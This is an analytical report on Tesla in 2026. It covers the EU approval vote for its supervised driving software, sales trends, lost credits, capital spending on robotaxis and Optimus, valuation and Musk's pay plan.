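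Tesla gave way in October and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept the old name in the United States, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). The new name is much more accurate, and it was an easy concession because it required no change to how the car drives.

### Winter roads and overtaking

The Nordic regulators also worried about ice. Traficom examined what happens when a car suddenly loses stability on a slippery road at higher speed. It was also concerned about overtaking, because many Finnish highways have one lane in each direction, with bends and hills that hide oncoming traffic. Tesla warns in its manual that the system doesn't work at its best on roads with sharp curves, yet the car may try to overtake there.

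RDW says its tests included extreme weather. Traficom acknowledged that cars with the system had coped with difficult conditions elsewhere and didn't need visible lane markings. Its overall view was positive, and it accepted that the software often makes safer decisions than a person. Its main remaining concern was whether a driver could correct the software's mistakes in time.

### Secrecy

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Popa reported that Tesla asked for the European safety file to stay sealed, and RDW says manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information that it can't always disclose. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* complained that a committee meeting behind closed doors could open the whole continent to hands-off city driving, and asked the Commission to pause the process.

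In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC added that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. Article 39, however, requires only equivalent safety. The stronger complaint is that nobody outside government can see the proof of that equivalence, although RDW has to send the voting governments a file with the test results.

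It is less clear who will watch for problems after approval. At a meeting on July 1, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyze safety reports for every country that accepted its decision. According to ETSC, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if something happened there. That gives rather little assurance to small countries that rely on the Dutch tests. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine such crashes and publish their findings, as they do in aviation, because a fault in one car may exist in thousands of others.

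### The count before December 15

France had been one of the most critical countries. It first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, and in September it announced its own tests. On December 4, its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favor. The ministry also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and attend promptly to drivers' feedback.

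The table assumes that every country that has approved FSD nationally will also vote for it. The population shares use Eurostat's 2025 figures.

| Likely supporters | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands and the nine others that had approved FSD by early November | 10 | 14% |
| Germany | 1 | 19% |
| France | 1 | 15% |
| Italy | 1 | 13% |
| Total | 13 | 61% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

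France's support is therefore crucial but not quite enough. Tesla also needs at least two more states with a combined population of about 17 million. Spain, Poland or Romania alone would meet the population requirement, and any second state would complete the count. Some of those votes may already be secure, since governments don't have to announce their positions beforehand.

Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission had confirmed that the system needed further safety-related changes before EU-wide approval. This need not cause another delay, because the chair can amend the proposal until the committee gives its opinion. Musk told shareholders on December 3 that he expected approval that month. The German and French positions make this more plausible than Tesla's forecast in April, but as of December 4 the committee had not voted.

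### What Tesla would gain

The most direct benefit is subscription income. Dutch owners pay €99 a month for the software, according to ElektrischeAuto.nl. If all of the nearly 40,000 Dutch cars that RDW counted in June had subscriptions, Tesla would collect about €48 million a year. Finland's roughly 6,500 suitable cars would bring in at most €7.7 million a year at the same price. Actual income would be lower if many owners did not subscribe, but Tesla would need little new equipment in cars it had already sold.

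Selling more cars could be worth more. Analysts expected the approval to help Tesla's weak European sales, according to Statement's *Tesla's Autopilot Receives Its First Approval in Europe* (2026). Tesla promoted the software with demonstration rides across Europe, and more than 13,000 people had taken one by April. But drivers who must still watch the road may not value the software enough to choose a Tesla over a cheaper car, and competitors will eventually be able to offer similar functions.

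Tesla's plan for Europe also requires supervised approval before driverless service. That approval is not a legal shortcut, because driverless cars fall under separate rules. Traficom thinks they may appear on Finnish roads as early as 2028. Other companies don't have to start with driver assistance. Waymo was preparing driverless robotaxis in London, outside the EU, when Electrek (2026) reported on the Dutch decision.

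Supervised driving lets Tesla learn how its software handles European streets while customers sit ready to correct it. Regulators could also use the record of that driving when they judge an application for driverless service. Musk has given no date for such a service in Europe.

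## Car sales, the end of the tax credit and the money moved to robotaxis

Tesla still earns most of its money by selling cars. Its car business brought in $20.56 billion of the company's $28.05 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). Tesla doesn't report robotaxi revenue separately.

Tesla's car sales fell in 2024 and 2025 but have been better in 2026, although news reports often describe them as falling. The table shows worldwide deliveries, which closely match sales.

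| Period | Deliveries | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.81 million | +38% |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | −1% |
| 2025 | 1.64 million | −9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 358,023 | +6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 480,126 | +25% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 486,532 | −2% |

In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla delivered 9% more cars than in the same months of 2025. It needs to deliver about 311,000 in the fourth quarter to beat its 2025 total, and about 484,000 to beat its 2023 record.

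### The $7,500 credit and the rush to claim it

Until September 30, 2025, the US government gave buyers of many new electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500, with limits on the buyer's income and the car's price. Starting in 2024, buyers could transfer the credit to the dealer and get the money off the price immediately. Congress ended the credit with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, so people had almost three months to buy a car before the credit expired.

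Many buyers bought their cars before the tax credit ended. Tesla delivered a record 497,099 cars in the third quarter of 2025, about 50,000 more than it built, and its stock of unsold cars fell from 24 days' supply to 10. In the next quarter it delivered 418,227. If demand would otherwise have been equal in the two quarters, about 39,000 sales moved from the fourth quarter to the third. This estimate is rough because the figures are worldwide and some of those buyers might otherwise have waited until 2026.

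Without the 39,000 extra sales from the rush a year earlier, deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 would have risen by 6% instead of falling by 2%. Tesla had also stopped making the Model S and Model X that spring. It delivered 8,295 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the third quarter, about half as many as a year before (Tesla, 2026). That drop accounts for nearly 75% of the overall decline.

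Tesla also seems to have been short of cars more than buyers. It blamed its lower car revenue partly on a lack of batteries for cars customers had ordered, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Tesla said its backlog of orders was the largest in four years, 苏 reported. Tesla delivered 22,000 more cars than it built that quarter, which fits its explanation, although lower prices helped attract those orders and companies like to blame supply.

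### Why deliveries fell in 2024 and 2025

The end of the credit can't explain most of the earlier decline. Tesla delivered about 153,000 fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, and more than 70% of that drop came in the first half of the year, while US buyers could still claim the credit. Tesla's sales also grew rapidly from 2020 through 2022, when its cars didn't qualify because the law then limited the credit for each manufacturer.

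Competition better explains the 2024 decline. Worldwide sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, grew by about a quarter that year while Tesla's fell slightly, so the growth went to other companies. China's BYD sold more fully electric cars than Tesla in 2025. Tesla's models were also aging. It had sold the Model 3 since 2017 and the Model Y since 2020, and the newer Cybertruck sold poorly. These two causes are hard to separate because an old model loses buyers faster when rivals keep launching new ones.

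Musk's politics probably made Tesla's 2025 sales worse. He led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, from January to May, and Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* describes a sales backlash. Deliveries fell 13% in the first quarter, but Tesla lost several weeks of production that quarter while switching its factories to an updated Model Y. The second quarter is better evidence of a backlash, because deliveries fell 13% again after the changeover.

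The recovery in 2026 is consistent with that backlash fading, but Tesla had also introduced cheaper Standard versions of the Model 3 and Model Y a week after the tax credit ended. In April, according to Alvarez, finance chief Taneja credited more affordable cars and said higher gas prices had helped after orders were already improving. Worldwide delivery figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

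### The income Tesla got from other carmakers

Tesla has also lost most of a second kind of credit, known as regulatory credits. Regulators in several markets limit the average emissions or fuel use of the cars each company sells. A company that does better than required can sell its surplus as credits to one that falls short. Tesla makes only electric cars, so it always has credits to sell, and they cost it almost nothing.

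The law that ended the tax credit also cut the federal penalty for missing US fuel economy standards to zero, so other carmakers had much less reason to buy regulatory credits. Tesla's income from these credits fell from $739 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $417 million a year later, CBT News reported. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen another 73%, to $113 million.

These sales had been supporting Tesla's profit. In the first quarter of 2026, they equaled 40% of its operating profit, which is profit before interest and tax.

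### Where the profit went

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory credits ($ million) | 417 | 542 | 380 | 146 | 113 |
| Research and development ($ billion) | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.95 | 2.37 | 2.76 |
| Operating profit ($ million) | 1,624 | 1,409 | 941 | 398 | 718 |
| Capital spending ($ billion) | 2.25 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 5.79 | 4.73 |
| Free cash flow ($ billion) | 3.99 | 1.42 | 1.44 | −1.09 | 1.53 |
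| FSD subscriptions (million) | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |

Tesla's operating profit was 56% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a drop of $906 million. Gross profit, the difference between revenue and the direct cost of what Tesla sold, rose by about $440 million despite the lost regulatory credits, but operating expenses rose by about $1.35 billion. Research and development accounted for $1.13 billion of that increase.

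Excluding regulatory credits, Tesla's gross margin on cars rose from 15.4% to 18.1%. Tesla reportedly attributed the improvement to its mix of models and regions and to FSD subscriptions. So Tesla's profit fell mainly because it chose to spend more on future products, and partly because it lost income it couldn't control.

### What the capital spending buys

Research costs reduce profit immediately, while capital spending on factories and equipment reduces it gradually as those assets age. Tesla's capital spending was about $8.5 billion in 2025, and the company planned to spend about $20 billion in 2026. In April it raised the plan to more than $25 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Boosts Spending Plan to $25 Billion for AI, Robot Push* (2026).

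The Cybercabs themselves cost very little compared with Tesla's total spending. At their retail price, the 1,224 Cybercabs registered in Texas by December 4 would be worth about $37 million. Tesla had spent $13.01 billion on all its projects by the end of September, more than 350 times as much. Even 125,000 Cybercabs, a full year's output at the Texas line's stated capacity, would be worth less than $4 billion.

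Taneja told investors in July that capital spending would grow for two or three years as Tesla expanded the robotaxi fleet, built up Optimus production and invested in computing, a chip plant and solar manufacturing, CFO Dive reported. Tesla hasn't published how much each will cost.

Some of the computing helps the robotaxis directly. Tesla had about 225 megawatts of AI training capacity in Texas in October and wanted 400 by the end of the year, for its cars and robots. The chip plant, Terafab, is a joint project with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and would supply both that company and Tesla's cars and robots. Musk didn't expect useful chips in large numbers until around the third quarter of 2028.

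Tesla is also investing in products it already sells, building plants for battery materials and for its Megapack grid batteries. Battery supply has limited car production all year, so this part of the spending could pay off even if the robotaxi business fails.

Tesla ended the Model S and Model X to make room for its Optimus robots. Musk said the last cars would be built in early May, and Tesla then cleared their production lines at its factory in Fremont, California. Tesla lost few sales as a result, because all its models other than the 3 and Y, including the Cybertruck, made up only about 3% of deliveries in 2025. But Optimus is even further from earning money than the Cybercab. Tesla started making the robots in the third quarter, and in October Musk didn't expect to deliver any to other companies until around the end of 2027.

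Axios suggested that the Model Y could be sidelined next, citing Tesla's statement that the Cybercab would begin to replace "the existing Model Y fleet". Tesla was most likely referring to the Model Ys it uses as robotaxis. It raised its stated Model Y capacity in Texas by half between July and October, and Musk said in October that he wanted to build 5 million vehicles a year by around 2030.

### The October cut and the cash

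On October 21, Tesla lowered its forecast for 2026 capital spending back to more than $20 billion. The change appeared in a regulatory filing but not in that day's shareholder letter, according to *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026). To reach $25 billion, Tesla would have had to spend about $12 billion in the last three months of the year, more than twice what it had ever spent in a quarter.

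Taneja said the savings came from managing the money efficiently. But Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, told Cailian Press that he needed to know whether Tesla had merely moved the spending between quarters or whether the robotaxi and Optimus projects were going much more slowly than expected.

Tesla has already incurred at least some of the spending that appears delayed. At the end of September, it owed $3.67 billion for equipment and construction it had already recorded, about $1 billion more than at the end of June.

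Those unpaid bills also inflate Tesla's free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending. Tesla reported $1.53 billion for the third quarter, while analysts had expected an outflow of almost $5 billion. But $2.59 billion came from changes in working capital, such as selling cars from stock or paying suppliers later, which Tesla can't repeat indefinitely. Without them, free cash flow would have been about minus $1.1 billion.

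Tesla isn't short of money, though. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, slightly more than at the start of the year, and had arranged to borrow up to $30 billion.

### FSD subscriptions already pay

FSD (Supervised) is the part of Tesla's autonomy business that already brings in substantial revenue. Subscriptions reached 1.74 million in the third quarter, up 67% from a year earlier. In North America, more than 75% of new cars came with a subscription, up from just over 55% in the second quarter. Tesla doesn't count free trials, but it doesn't say how many customers later cancel.

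If everyone counted as a subscriber paid the US price of $99 a month, Tesla would collect about $2.1 billion a year, or 2% of its revenue. The real amount is lower because the count includes people who bought outright and pay nothing each month.

The 700,000 subscriptions added over the year would bring in at most about $208 million a quarter, roughly two thirds of the $304 million a quarter that Tesla lost in regulatory credits over the same period. Subscription income is probably more dependable than credit income, since it doesn't rely on other carmakers missing emissions targets.

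Robotaxi revenue is small by comparison. Tesla's cars drove about 1.1 million driverless miles a week this fall. If passengers were aboard for 60% of those miles and paid $2 a mile, Tesla would collect about $69 million a year, roughly one thirtieth of the upper estimate for FSD.

Taneja said in April that Tesla now treats FSD as the product and the "vehicle as only the delivery mechanism". Tesla therefore can't simply abandon car sales for robotaxis. It needs new owners to keep FSD subscriptions growing, and it uses recordings from their cars to train the software.

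### What investors are paying for

Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on October 21, making the 3.95 billion shares listed in Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) worth about $1.5 trillion. Without the roughly 424 million shares that Musk has yet to earn under his 2025 pay plan, the total was about $1.4 trillion, more than 400 times Tesla's net profit over the previous four quarters.

Even on a generous estimate of what Tesla's existing businesses are worth, more than four fifths of its market value, about $1.1 trillion, depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. In those four quarters, Tesla had about $3.5 billion in operating profit after spending $8.9 billion on research and development. If it could stop all that research without losing any customers, it would make about $12.3 billion before tax, or $9.7 billion after tax at 21%. At 20 times earnings, a high valuation for a carmaker, the existing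 businesses would be worth about $195 billion. Adding Tesla's cash brings the total to $240 billion.

Supporters disagree about where that growth will come from. ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's firm, published a model in June 2024 in which robotaxis made up nearly 90% of Tesla's value in 2029. Musk has said that the Optimus robot will one day make up 80% of Tesla's value, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, which would leave 20% for robotaxis and all its other businesses.

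At 30 times earnings, robotaxis would need to make about $37 billion a year to justify the $1.1 trillion on their own. A taxi that carries passengers for 120 miles a day at a profit of 50 cents a mile earns about $21,900 a year. Tesla would need about 1.7 million of them, more than 850 times as many as it had registered in Texas by December 4.

In January, the Wedbush analyst Dan Ives thought Tesla could be worth $2 trillion within a year, and $3 trillion by the end of 2026 if everything went well. His forecast depended on Tesla starting full-scale production of its robotaxis and robots, which it hasn't done. A possible merger with SpaceX, which the two companies were discussing in October, makes Tesla's future value harder to estimate.

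### Musk's pay plan

In November 2025, shareholders approved a pay plan that offers Musk shares in 12 blocks. To earn each block, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level, starting at $2 trillion, and meet one of 12 operating goals. Eight of the goals concern earnings, and the table lists the other four.

| Goal | Latest figure | Share of goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles delivered since Tesla was founded | Just over 10 million | 50% |
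| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | 1.74 million | 17% |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | 1,958 registered in Texas | 0.2% |
| 1 million Optimus robots delivered | None to outside customers | 0% |

The goal of 10 million FSD subscriptions doesn't seem to require unsupervised driving, because Tesla says it counts subscriptions the way the pay plan does, and the current total consists of customers who have to watch the road. Tesla would reach the goal in about eight years if it kept adding 260,000 subscriptions a quarter, as it did this summer, or in less than three and a half years at the past year's growth rate.

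Musk could therefore meet the goals for deliveries and subscriptions with cars that people drive or supervise. He still wouldn't get any shares unless Tesla's market value rose enough, and investors probably won't value the company at $2 trillion without more progress on robotaxis or robots.

The plan is already reducing Tesla's profit. In April, Taneja said the company considered one of the goals likely to be met, so it had to start recording the cost of those shares.

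### Is Tesla giving up a good business for a better one?

The case for Tesla's strategy is that selling cars is a hard business. Competition keeps prices low, the US tax credit is gone and regulatory credits are disappearing. A carmaker earns most of its money from a car when it sells it, while a robotaxi could earn fares for years. If driverless taxis become common, a company that only sells cars could also lose customers to them. On this view, Tesla should invest while it still has cash and a large fleet, even if profits fall for a few years.

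Critics can point to an operating margin of 2.6% and a robotaxi service that brings in almost no revenue. Tesla is also spending some of the money on Optimus and chips, so success with robotaxis would not be enough for the whole plan to succeed. Most of the cost of this year's investment has not yet been deducted from profit. If Tesla spends $20 billion and the equipment lasts ten years on average, it will deduct $2 billion a year in depreciation, more than half its operating profit over the past four quarters.

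Tesla's deliveries are up 9% in 2026 and its cars are making more money before research costs, which weakens the claim that it is leaving a shrinking business. Tesla can therefore better afford the new projects, but it is also giving up more if they fail, because it could have spent some of the money on new models for people who want to drive. Its 2024 decision to cancel the inexpensive car with a steering wheel looks more costly now that cheaper versions of its old models have helped bring buyers back.

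Investing in robotaxis is still a reasonable risk, because the cars already carry passengers and the taxis themselves need only a small share of the money. Tesla has not yet published anything that shows the whole program is worth $1.1 trillion.

If Tesla used up $5 billion of its cash every quarter, as analysts had expected for the third quarter, its reserves would last until about the end of 2028 without borrowing. Musk expects robotaxi revenue to become significant in 2027, so that revenue could come a year late and Tesla would still have money left.
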